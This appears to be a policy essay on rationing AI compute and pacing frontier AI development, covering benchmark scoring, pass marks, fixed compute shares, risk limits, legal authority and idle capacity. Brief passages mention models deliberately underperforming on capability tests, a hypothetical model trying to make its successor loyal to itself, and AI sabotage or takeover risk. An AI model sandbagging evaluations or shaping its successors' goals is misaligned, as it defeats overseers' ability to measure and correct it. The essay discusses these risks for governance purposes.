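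Developers can game tests too, or get misleading scores without trying. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores only because their companies' filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Such filters protect the public, but anyone who stole the model could run it without them. On R-Judge, a test of whether models can spot unsafe behaviour, Wang and colleagues calculated that answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested. A different scoring method would give that strategy only 0.5, the same as guessing.

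### Helping the more careful developer

Even a perfect measure of safety would not settle who should get more compute, because rivals react. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer spends Xₚ on performance and Xₛ on safety, its performance p and safety s are

p = B × Xₚᵝ

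s = A × Xₛᵅ / pᶿ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly each improves with compute. When the safety tax, θ, is high, a more powerful system is much harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. Its chance of not causing a disaster is s / (1 + s), or 80 percent if s is 4. The winner gets a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, which harms everyone.

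Extra compute does not necessarily improve safety. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, a developer that doubles its spending on both tasks lowers s by about 16 percent, because the gain in performance makes the system harder to secure. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

They then ask which of two unequal developers to subsidise. In the main version, the more safety-conscious developer is the one that thinks safety is harder to achieve. Subsidising it is better than subsidising its rival if their beliefs differ enough, because a developer that thinks safety is trivially easy will spend too little on it. If the difference is modest, subsidising the safety-conscious developer often reduces safety. Their chart for this case compares the two possible recipients, so it doesn't show whether subsidising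 neither would be better.

The mechanism is clearest in another version, where the careful developer expects to lose more from a disaster. When it gets cheaper compute, its rival falls behind and cuts back on safety to keep up. As an invented example, suppose the subsidy raises the careful developer's chance of avoiding a disaster from 90 to 94 percent but lowers the rival's from 80 to 74 percent. If either can cause a disaster, the chance of avoiding one altogether falls from 72 to about 70 percent. Subsidising the less careful developer can work better, because a lead lets it spend more on safety, while its careful rival is less willing to cut back on safety to keep up.

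A very large subsidy to one developer avoids the problem, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. This depends on the prize for winning being fixed. A developer that valued more powerful AI for its own sake might keep racing even without competitors.

Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and reported the patterns that held, but they did not prove these results. The main finding about safety-conscious developers also depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, and it fails if every developer can. Developers in the model know one another's beliefs, choose once and cannot leave the race.

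Under a quota, a rival can't respond by buying more compute, as it could under a subsidy. But the rival can still move compute from safety to performance, so the danger remains. A rule that rewards one developer for safety should therefore also limit how much compute the others can move away from safety.

### Pass marks instead of rankings

The best argument for using imperfect evidence is that an allocation rule that ignores safety still favors some developers. Grandfathering, for example, gives the most compute to whoever bought the most chips, even if that developer is reckless. Differences in safety also seem to be measurable. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company had built them, although the sample was small and the study can't show why.

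Checking developers against a minimum standard requires less evidence than ranking them. Every developer that met the standard would qualify for compute, and a separate rule would divide the supply among them. The US export rule of January 2025 took this approach to security.

Suppose developers F and G have true safety levels of 55 and 50, and each test score has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 points. G will score higher than F about 36 percent of the time, so allocating by rank would often reward the less safe developer. With a pass mark of 30, G would fail only about 2 percent of the time and F less than 1 percent. A developer with a true level of 10 would pass about 2 percent of the time. The pass mark is unreliable only for developers whose true level is close to it, and one at exactly 30 has an even chance of passing.

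Some tests that are useless for ranking models could still be used with a pass mark. On three of the HELM Safety tests that Stewart and colleagues examined, models have average pass rates of 92 to 94 percent, so the scores barely separate them, but a model that did much worse would stand out. A pass mark also weakens the feedback between scores and compute, because once both D and E have passed, D gets no extra compute for scoring 96 instead of 60.

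Each serious danger should have its own pass mark. With a single pass mark for the total score, a developer could offset poor protection against biological weapons by doing well on copyright. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 79 percent reduce safety to pass or fail rates and ignore how severe a failure is. Pass marks should also cover security and incident handling, because *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI testing, cautions against basing policy decisions on test results alone.

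A pass mark also has serious drawbacks. It gives developers no reason to exceed the minimum, and a developer that falls just short gets nothing, which creates pressure to lower the mark. According to Min, the Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have recently weakened or dropped their own standards for when to stop development. Someone other than the developers should therefore set the marks. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, so a rationer might have to pay for newcomers' audits to avoid shutting them out.

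A rationer that still wants to give more compute to developers with higher scores should make the gaps between quotas smaller than the gaps between scores. If half of the variation in scores is measurement error and the average score is 50, the best estimates for two developers that score 60 and 40 are 55 and 45. Quotas proportional to those estimates would give them 55 and 45 percent of the compute.

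## Fixed compute shares against safety cases in plans to slow frontier AI

Quotas determine how much compute each developer has. A government that wanted to slow AI development could instead leave those totals alone and restrict what developers do with their compute. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools for "pacing" automated AI development, which means deliberately controlling its speed. The following month came the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress. It has four options:

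- A temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their compute for external inference, which would leave none for training.
- Fixed shares. Each company would spend at least 70 percent of its compute on external inference and at least 25 percent on published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making its models more capable.
- A nine-month rule. Companies could use AI models to help with AI research only if they had finished training those models at least nine months earlier.
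- A risk limit. Outside assessors would estimate the risk that each company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, for example, 1 percent a month.

The group would start with the pause, then adopt either fixed shares or the nine-month rule while working towards the risk limit, which takes the most preparation. It regards the pause as a stopgap because companies could still stockpile data for later training, and human researchers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models.

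### Fixed shares of each company's compute

The percentages govern how each company divides its own compute, so they leave the companies' relative sizes as they were. Suppose that developers A, B and C own 70, 20 and 10 thousand chips:

| Use | Minimum or maximum share | A (thousand chips) | B (thousand chips) | C (thousand chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External inference | At least 70% | 49.0 | 14.0 | 7.0 |
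| Published safety research | At least 25% | 17.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Advancing capabilities | At most 5% | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A can still put seven times as many chips as C into advancing capabilities. The rule therefore works like grandfathering among developers, and C can't use more chips for this purpose even if it is much safer than A. If the government exempted C as too small to matter, C could use all 10 thousand of its chips to advance capabilities, nearly three times as many as A could.

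A fixed share also lets the compute used to advance capabilities grow with a company's total compute. At a 5 percent share, a company can use one more chip for this work for every 20 it buys. Suppose a company cuts the work from 70 percent of its compute to 5 percent, while its total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chip capacity recently did. The work would be back to its old amount of compute in less than three years.

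The same percentages would also affect companies differently. Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its compute bill on external inference in the first half of 2026, so it would have to multiply that share by at least 2.6 to reach 70 percent. Many of its customers have been running into usage caps, so it could probably sell some of the extra capacity. A research company with few customers would find it much harder to get enough outside work for 70 percent of its chips.

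Companies could disguise some capability research as external inference. For example, an outside firm could use a company's model to generate training data and sell the data back to the company. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customer data or any other data they keep from external inference. Auditors with about as much access as a privileged employee would check how companies use their compute. If penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient.

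Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post saw a weakness in this arrangement, because the main example of employee-level access is voluntary. Anthropic gave this access to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and can withdraw it. A company would be most tempted to do so when an audit was about to restrict its training. One commenter pointed out that bank examiners have a legal right to enter and can arrive unannounced. AI auditors would need similar powers.

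The group also wants the government to measure how capable the companies' models are, including unreleased ones, and to adjust the minimum shares if progress is too fast or too slow. Relying on these measurements brings back some of the testing problems that a formula seems to avoid, because a company could gain by training its models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on AI research tasks and by having AI systems search the company's work for signs of deliberate underperformance.

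### Publication as a substitute for judging research

A compute minimum for safety research would normally bring back the problem of deciding which projects count, since many serve both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project expects a regulator to find this very difficult, because companies know far more about their own work than the regulator does.

Its solution is to make companies publish what they do with the 25 percent. A company that used this compute to find a better training method would pay for all the research but share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to try. Auditors could then mainly check that the company had published its work, without having to judge the purpose of each project. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to non-profits that work on AI safety.

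Publishing capability research removes much of the private reward for doing it, but a discovery that helps every company at once could still speed up the whole industry. Large companies would also benefit more than small ones because they have more chips to use it on.

Requiring companies to publish all their code could make the safety research worse, because they might avoid testing safety methods on their production systems for fear of revealing how those systems work. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to tolerate even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish all results and most code, with exceptions agreed in advance, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to approve further redactions. Once the system seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability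 progress, the government would raise the minimum to around 25 percent.

The auditors would still need some judgement, because the group wants them to make sure that redactions don't hide advances in capabilities. But they would judge only the exceptions, which is a much smaller job than classifying every project.

When the group modelled the fixed shares, it assumed that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of the company's compute would, bringing the effective share for capabilities to 10 percent. This assumes that a fifth of the value of the safety compute leaks into capability work. If half leaked, the effective share would be 17.5 percent, so the slowdown depends heavily on how well publication works.

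### Where each rule adds time

The AI Futures Project's modelling starts at a milestone the project calls Automated Coder, when AI can fully automate software engineering. In this modelling, most of the extra time from a constant compute share comes at relatively low levels of capability.

For example, suppose that at full speed AI would spend 12 months in an early stage, 4 months in a middle stage and 2 months in a final stage. A rule that halved the speed throughout would add 12 months to the early stage and only 2 to the final one. The group would prefer to add more time to the final stage than to the early one, because moving too fast is riskiest near the end and the AI systems available by then could help more with safety research and governance.

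The nine-month rule does better on this point. In the group's modelling, it allows faster progress than fixed shares at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. When progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one, so the rule slows developers only a little, but when progress is fast, the older model is far behind. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect.

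The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would usually get a new model before its developer could use it for research, which would give society more time to react. But auditors would have to decide what counts as using a model for AI research. A commenter on the post added that it is hard to say when a model's training has ended, and that capabilities could build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were behaving as intended.

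### A monthly limit on risk

All these rules slow AI down whether or not a particular piece of work is dangerous. Under the risk limit, a company could go faster if it had a good safety case. Several outside organisations, each with employee-level access, would estimate the risk from the company's planned operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates.

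To illustrate the limit, the AI Futures Project supposes that getting from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task takes 1.5 years at full speed. It estimates the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent without the limit and around 40 percent with it, if the United States also has to stay ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that averages roughly 1 percent per company per month.

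The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. If n companies each run a monthly risk of r for m months, and the risks are independent, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿᵐ

With r at 1 percent, three companies and 18 months, the total is about 42 percent. The same formula exposes a difficulty with a fixed monthly limit:

| Companies at the 1 percent limit | Months | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17% |
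| 3 | 18 | 42% |
| 3 | 30 | 60% |
| 6 | 18 | 66% |

A slower transition would carry more total risk if every company kept using its full 1 percent risk limit, so the limit would have to fall as the transition got longer or as more companies reached the frontier. Giving each company the same risk limit could also reward companies for splitting up, as giving each an equal share of chips could.

The group acknowledges that 1 percent is extraordinarily high. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1 percent risk spread over the hours in a month is nearly 14,000 times that limit, and the possible harm is far worse. But the group thinks that keeping the risk down to even 1 percent could be extremely hard if AI were improving very quickly.

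A risk limit gives companies reasons for caution that fixed shares don't. Suppose a company discovers that a model has been trying to make its successor loyal to itself. Fixed shares would slow the company's work but wouldn't give it a new reason to withdraw the model. Under a risk limit, the assessors' estimate of the risk would rise, and the company would have to withdraw the model or lower the estimate some other way. Companies could also gain by switching to algorithms that need ten times as much compute but are safer, or by spending more on monitoring.

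The arrangement depends on how good the assessors are. METR's risk report on AI companies contains no numerical estimates of risk, so outside assessors have little practice making them. Companies would also pressure assessors to call their systems safe. The limit covers short periods, so it might not do enough to encourage research that produces results only years later.

Political abuse may be the most serious problem. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.4 percent. With equal weights the average is 0.9 percent, and the company passes. If the government doubles the weight of the least favourable assessor, the average rises to just over 1 percent and the company fails. The group would apply the same weights to every company, which makes it harder to target one, but officials could still choose weights knowing which companies they would hurt.

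Officials would find it harder to punish one company through fixed shares than through safety cases, because the same percentages apply to every company. A company could still bribe someone to ignore a violation, but investigators could compare its records with the required percentages. It might be impossible to prove that an assessor's risk estimate was biased.

The group considers a well-run risk limit the best of its options, but a badly run one could displace rules that are harder to game. Because no one has much experience with risk estimates, fixed shares look like the better place to start. Meanwhile, assessors could publish risk estimates so that others could examine their reasoning before the estimates had legal force.

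### When the limits would begin

The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should apply by the time companies reach Automated Coder, which its team members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Its team members disagree about whether strict limits would help now, but all support a moderate trial, and they suggest starting with a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also makes stricter rules depend on evidence of danger. In 2026 it proposed that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company then crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that work to either putting existing AI to wider use, by running models for customers and building new applications, or research that makes further automation safer.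 This research includes strengthening society's defences as well as the models themselves.

The compute would go to roughly the same places as under the 70 and 25 percent minimums, but the institute does not fix the shares, and no compute would be redirected until a company crossed a threshold. AI could still progress much faster than it does today. The institute is cautious because the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models put it on a faster path, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no general acceleration as of August 2026.

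The institute also gives five criteria for policies that the government could adopt soon. Such policies should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, impose little burden if the risks turn out to be low, avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and avoid creating a regulator that is likely to be misused. Fixed shares do well on the spread of existing AI, since 70 percent of compute would serve customers, but they restrict both harmless and dangerous capability research. A risk limit is better targeted but creates the kind of powerful regulator that the institute worries about.

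The institute's own scheme avoids these problems partly by leaving the hardest choices open. It doesn't set the thresholds or settle whether the government should try to influence where the freed compute goes. Most of its 23 recommendations are preparations, such as giving the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and developing technology to verify how data centres use their chips.

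OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a more definite measure for deciding when to stop. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, he proposed common limits that would rest partly on log-perplexity, the measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that a model gave to each of the N tokens (words or pieces of words) that actually came next, then

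log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of OpenAI's scores. The third column below converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
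|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. They could then set a new limit and milestone. Pachocki thinks they need to agree soon because AI could lead to a rapid series of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

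OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry limits on AI development but did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to do Rosario (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. The plan also doesn't specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

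Unlike fixed shares, a common limit would stop the leader first while its rivals could keep catching up. If one milestone lifted the limit for everyone, developers might leave the expensive monitoring research to others. If each developer had to reach the milestone itself, those with better monitoring could move ahead, and the limit would work like a need-based rule.

Pachocki himself lists weaknesses of the measure, as quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. The score is hard to compare across developers, it doesn't correspond to any particular task, and nobody knows how low it can go. It also misses improvements made after the initial training on text, including step-by-step reasoning.

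That omission is large. The newsletter thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the models became much more capable. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. The test is also narrow, because OpenAI measured its scores on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

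Some of these problems can be fixed. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring prediction error per byte of text, so that scores would not depend on how each developer splits text into tokens. A METR employee quoted by thezvi considers the score a much better measure than compute for pacing AI development, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. The score would be most useful as one warning sign among several, because a limit based on it alone would encourage developers to improve their models in ways it doesn't measure.

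### Legal authority in the United States

The AI Futures Project says the US government could require companies to slow down today with little setup. A commenter on its post replied that no law allows this, since no statute mentions compute allocation or limits on training.

The closest candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to boost production for the Korean War. Title I lets the president give defence orders priority and allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. AI chips might qualify. The commenter objects that the law exists to make factories produce more, so using it to make data centres do less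 would reverse its purpose.

Courts have little precedent on the allocation power, which the law firm Jones Walker says has been largely untested since the Korean War. In February, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic drop restrictions on military use of its models. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein concludes that whether the Act allows this depends on what the government demands, and that the law's ambiguities could help either side. Bloomberg Law warned in *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) that carrying out the threat could start a massive legal fight. An order to cut AI research would probably also lead to a major legal fight.

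The Act is better suited to gathering information or supplying chips than to holding a company to a 5 percent share. The Biden administration used it to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests, in an order since rescinded, as Rozenshtein recounts in Lawfare. Title III lets the government buy goods to strengthen industries that defence needs, which could help it acquire chips for a public computing system or a compute reserve. When Rozenshtein wrote, the Act ran only through September 2026, so any later use needs another extension.

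Even people who favour using the Act for AI advise restraint. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a CSET paper, recommends updating the law and suggests its allocation power may be more appropriate in an emergency. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argues that Congress should seriously consider reforms before renewing such broad powers.

The commenter also ruled out the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise peacetime tariffs, partly because no president had used it that way before. No president has used either law to slow a technology.

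The remaining option is a new statute. The commenter estimated that passing one, setting up an agency and writing the rules would take four to six years, which is longer than the AI Futures Project expects to have. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law about eight months after Enron went bankrupt, and the Dodd-Frank Act nearly two years after the financial crash of September 2008. Another commenter answered that Congress has passed emergency bills within days, as it did after the attacks of September 2001.

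Congress could probably pass a short pause that quickly. Fixed shares would take longer, because someone has to train auditors and write rules on publication. A risk limit would take even longer. The AI Futures Project accepts that some of its proposals may require Congress to act, and creating an agency with the power to compel audits may require it too. The Democrats' victories in November's midterm elections could lead to new attempts to regulate AI, though President Trump has opposed broad restrictions.

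### Whether China would catch up

A slowdown that applied only to American companies might end the American lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is about four to eight months behind but would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns so much from them. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and use methods that American companies have already shown to work.

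ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion. It puts the gap at six to seven months and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow the United States so closely. It relies on work by the Institute for Progress, which found that leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. The institute calculates from past trends that this advantage alone should put the American developers about 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes about half of that gap.

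A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so these estimates suggest that each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, if the relationship is roughly logarithmic. Halving the compute that American companies use for capabilities would eventually set them back about three months. A cut from 70 percent to the effective 10 percent in the AI Futures Project's modelling would set them back about nine months.

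According to ChinaTalk, limits on compute would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. On these rough figures, that is convincing for moderate limits but much less certain for the 70 and 25 percent minimums if they lasted for years, because only about four months of the 13-month lead would remain, and distillation could shrink that further.

Recent American restrictions may have created more room to slow down. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, rented chips abroad supply nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost both, by the same arithmetic it would fall almost three months further behind. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months. But the restrictions could also speed up China's move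 to its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

A 70 percent minimum for external inference would encourage American companies to serve their models to as many customers as possible, which could give Chinese developers more chances to copy them. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new protections have cut the data lost in this way by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Published safety research would also be available in China, which is one reason the AI Futures Project would let companies redact sensitive code and would not make them publish all their research.

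ChinaTalk also considers making companies hold back finished models for longer. Chinese developers would then be learning from older models, so the gap might stay the same or widen. The delay would not slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies, although the government could combine it with limits on compute.

The AI Futures Project adds that a fast American company with poor security may be developing AI for China, because a capable state could steal its models soon after training. Slowing down while improving security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. If China still seemed close to dominance, the government could lift the limits. This works only if officials can tell in time how far behind China is, and public releases are an imperfect guide because companies can keep their best models private for months.

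## Idle capacity under each rule

Plans to slow AI leave some compute unused on purpose. A rule for sharing out scarce chips can do so by accident, if it gives one developer more than it can use while others go short. Idle capacity is compute that someone holds but does not use, and it has four main causes:

- A developer's share is larger than its need.
- The chips have no electricity or building.
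- Work arrives unevenly, so chips that are busy in the afternoon have nothing to do at night.
- A developer holds chips back to keep them from its rivals.

Oversized shares and hoarding are the only causes of idle capacity that come from the allocation rule. Missing power lines and uneven work over the week leave compute idle under any rule, although a ban on lending makes uneven work more wasteful.

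### What each rule leaves unused

Developers A, B and C can use 60, 50 and 20 thousand of the 100 thousand chips available. If they can't pass chips on to one another, the rules produce these results:

| Rule | Idle chips (thousand) | Who holds them | Unmet demand (thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 13.3 | C | 43.3 |
| Share of existing chips | 10.0 | A | 40.0 |
| Share of chips kept busy last year | 0.9 | A | 30.9 |
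| Share of employees | 0 | Nobody | 30.0 |
| Uniform rule, with honest requests | 0 | Nobody | 30.0 |

With equal shares, C has 13.3 thousand chips that it can't use, while A is short by 26.7 thousand and B by 16.7 thousand. Dividing the chips according to existing holdings gives A 10 thousand too many, while B is short by 30 thousand and C by 10 thousand. The employee formula leaves no chips idle, but only because the invented headcounts happen to give no developer more than it can use.

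The idle capacity under a need-based rule depends on how well and how quickly reviewers work. If they rewarded C's safety record with 35 thousand chips, 15 thousand would sit idle, more than under equal shares. A five-month review that held up all 100 thousand chips would waste about three times as much capacity as a year of equal shares.

Lending can recover most of the capacity that a formula leaves idle. Suppose C keeps its right to 33.3 thousand chips but lends the 13.3 thousand it doesn't need equally to A and B. This gives A and B 40 thousand each, as under the uniform rule, and raises the number of chips in use by 15 percent. Under the formula based on existing chips, A has 10 thousand spare chips, and lending them raises use by 11 percent.

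C can also recall its chips, which it couldn't do after a permanent sale. If C needs all 33.3 thousand for the last three months of the year, A and B still have the extra chips for the first nine months, a gain of 10 thousand chip-years (one chip-year is one chip running for a year).

### How to measure idleness

The amount of idle capacity depends on how it is measured. The allocation rate is the share of chips assigned to a job, while utilisation is the share of total chip time spent working. If a cluster assigns 80 of its 100 chips and those 80 are busy half the time, its allocation rate is 80 percent and its utilisation is 40 percent. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) counts a machine as idle only if its GPU use stays below 5 percent for 30 minutes.

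A third measure, model FLOPs utilisation, is the share of a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed that goes into running or training the model. The Information reported about 11 percent for xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, which has around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so this figure doesn't mean that 89 percent of them were idle. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (ypyl, 2026), a short second-hand summary, gives 40 percent as typical of other AI laboratories. At that level, xAI would get 3.6 times as much work from the same chips. Such inefficiency can matter far more than the 13 percent that equal shares waste in the example, and changing the quotas would not fix it.

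### Borrowing inside shared clusters

Universities and companies often divide a cluster among teams by fixed quotas, so their records show what happens when teams can't use one another's spare chips. For *DeepShare*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) spent a week monitoring a university cluster of 219 GPUs where twelve groups had fixed monthly quotas. Jobs were queuing even though average utilisation was 19.8 percent. Researchers submitted most of their work during the day, used up their group's quota in a burst and then left the chips idle until the next burst. Jobs with less than 30 minutes of work typically waited 47 minutes.

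Quotas only partly explain figures like these. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found 29 percent utilisation over ten days on another cluster, where jobs that needed several GPUs waited a median of two days. Such a job can't start until enough GPUs are free at once, so some of them may stay idle while it waits.

DeepShare, the system that Wang, Zhou and colleagues built, lets groups borrow idle chips. Each group labels its jobs as guaranteed, which count against its quota, or best-effort, which run on borrowed chips and may lose them at any moment. The system then scores how well it is serving each group. If group i has a quota of qᵢ, currently wants Dᵢ chips for guaranteed jobs and has Aᵢ of them, its score is

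Qᵢ = Aᵢ / min(qᵢ, Dᵢ)

A group that wants no chips gets a score of 1. Suppose group C has lent out 13.3 thousand of its 33.3 thousand chips and now wants 30 thousand. It has only 20 thousand, so its score is 20/30, or 0.67, and the system takes chips back from borrowers. Group A can't gain by claiming to need 120 thousand, because the formula ignores any demand above its quota, which removes one reason to inflate orders.

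The researchers tested the system with 50 jobs on 16 Nvidia A100 chips. With fixed quotas, the batch took 74 minutes. Borrowing cut that to 56 minutes and reduced the average wait by 37 percent. In a larger simulation, utilisation rose from about 40 percent to 71 percent, but much of that gain came from running two jobs on one chip and from better scheduling.

Borrowing can hurt lenders if nobody protects them. When the researchers stopped DeepShare from using its scores, groups had at least 95 percent of their entitlement at only about 66 percent of checks, down from about 92 percent. Utilisation stayed about the same or rose slightly, so a rationer who looked only at utilisation would have missed the harm.

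Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has tried something similar on a much larger scale. It already lent idle GPUs to cheap, interruptible jobs, but often had to evict those jobs. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that forecasts how many chips each part of the organisation will need and lends out only what is likely to be left over. The paper compares a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs in January 2024, before the system was in use, and in October. The allocation rate rose by between 7 and 23 percent, depending on the type of chip, and the eviction rate fell below 10 percent. Other changes during that time may have contributed, and a higher allocation rate doesn't necessarily mean that the chips were busier.

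Reservations can also reduce idle capacity. *The National Research Platform* (2025) reports that average utilisation across a shared American research cluster, which now has more than 1,400 GPUs, rose from 21 to 31 percent after its managers introduced reservations for A100s.

These results probably overstate what frontier developers would gain. A university researcher may need chips for an afternoon, while a large training run needs thousands for months. In Duan and colleagues' simulations, promising borrowers four uninterrupted hours instead of one raised their average wait from about 10 minutes to 52, because the system could lend fewer chips. Borrowed chips would suit external inference and short experiments better than a major training run.

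Companies also need a reason to lend. A cluster's operator controls all its chips and can reassign them automatically, but C might rather leave its chips idle than help A. The rationer could make lending compulsory or let C charge for it.

### China's underused data centres

China has had idle chips and a shortage at the same time. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. The waste came from poor investment decisions rather than quotas. Local governments and companies had rushed to build data centres, many of them in the wrong place or unsuited to the work customers wanted.

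By November 2026, industry experts were instead complaining of surplus and shortage at the same time, according to Prime, a Russian news agency citing the Chinese outlet Yicai. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai computing company, blamed mismatches in chip type, timing and location. An executive at Tencent's cloud business for financial firms said demand was growing three times as fast as supply.

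Goldman Sachs found in July that customers were filling new data centres in China more slowly than expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*. The bank also estimated that Chinese chips deliver only 10 to 30 percent as much compute per watt as imported ones.

The Chinese government is trying to pool computing capacity. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, a state-media report, says that a national platform can now schedule work on 110,000 petaflops (a measure of arithmetic speed). That equals about 7 percent of the country's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Pooling can help when users need chips at different times, or when idle chips are far from users who can tolerate delays. It can't make old chips suitable for training a frontier model, so a quota that treated all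 idle chips as equally useful would overstate how much capacity China could recover.

### American chips waiting for electricity

In the United States, some chips that have been bought can't run for lack of power. Business Insider reported in October that Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia server racks in August and about $3 billion worth a month after that. According to Singh (2026), in *Explained*, Amazon was storing some of this equipment in warehouses because certain data centres lacked the electricity to run it. An Amazon spokesperson called keeping finished hardware close to where it will be installed "best business practice". IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* cautions that the report doesn't show that all the racks are idle.

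More equipment may sit idle. Singh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data-centre developers will be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028. In April, TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* reported that between a third and a half of the American data centres planned for 2026 were likely to be delayed or cancelled.

A rationer could reduce this waste by asking developers to prove they have enough electricity before it releases chips. One of these racks holds 72 GPUs and can draw up to 142 kilowatts, so a developer that wanted 10,000 GPUs would need to show that it had about 20 megawatts ready.

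Amazon takes ownership of racks early partly to secure scarce supply, and some formulas would give it another reason to do so. Grandfathering by existing chips would increase Amazon's next quota by counting racks still in a warehouse, whereas a formula based on past use would not count them until Amazon switched them on.

### Renting a rival's spare capacity

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that SpaceX owns and that was built for xAI. The deal gave Anthropic more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts of capacity within a month, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026), and Anthropic relaxed the usage limits for its paying customers.

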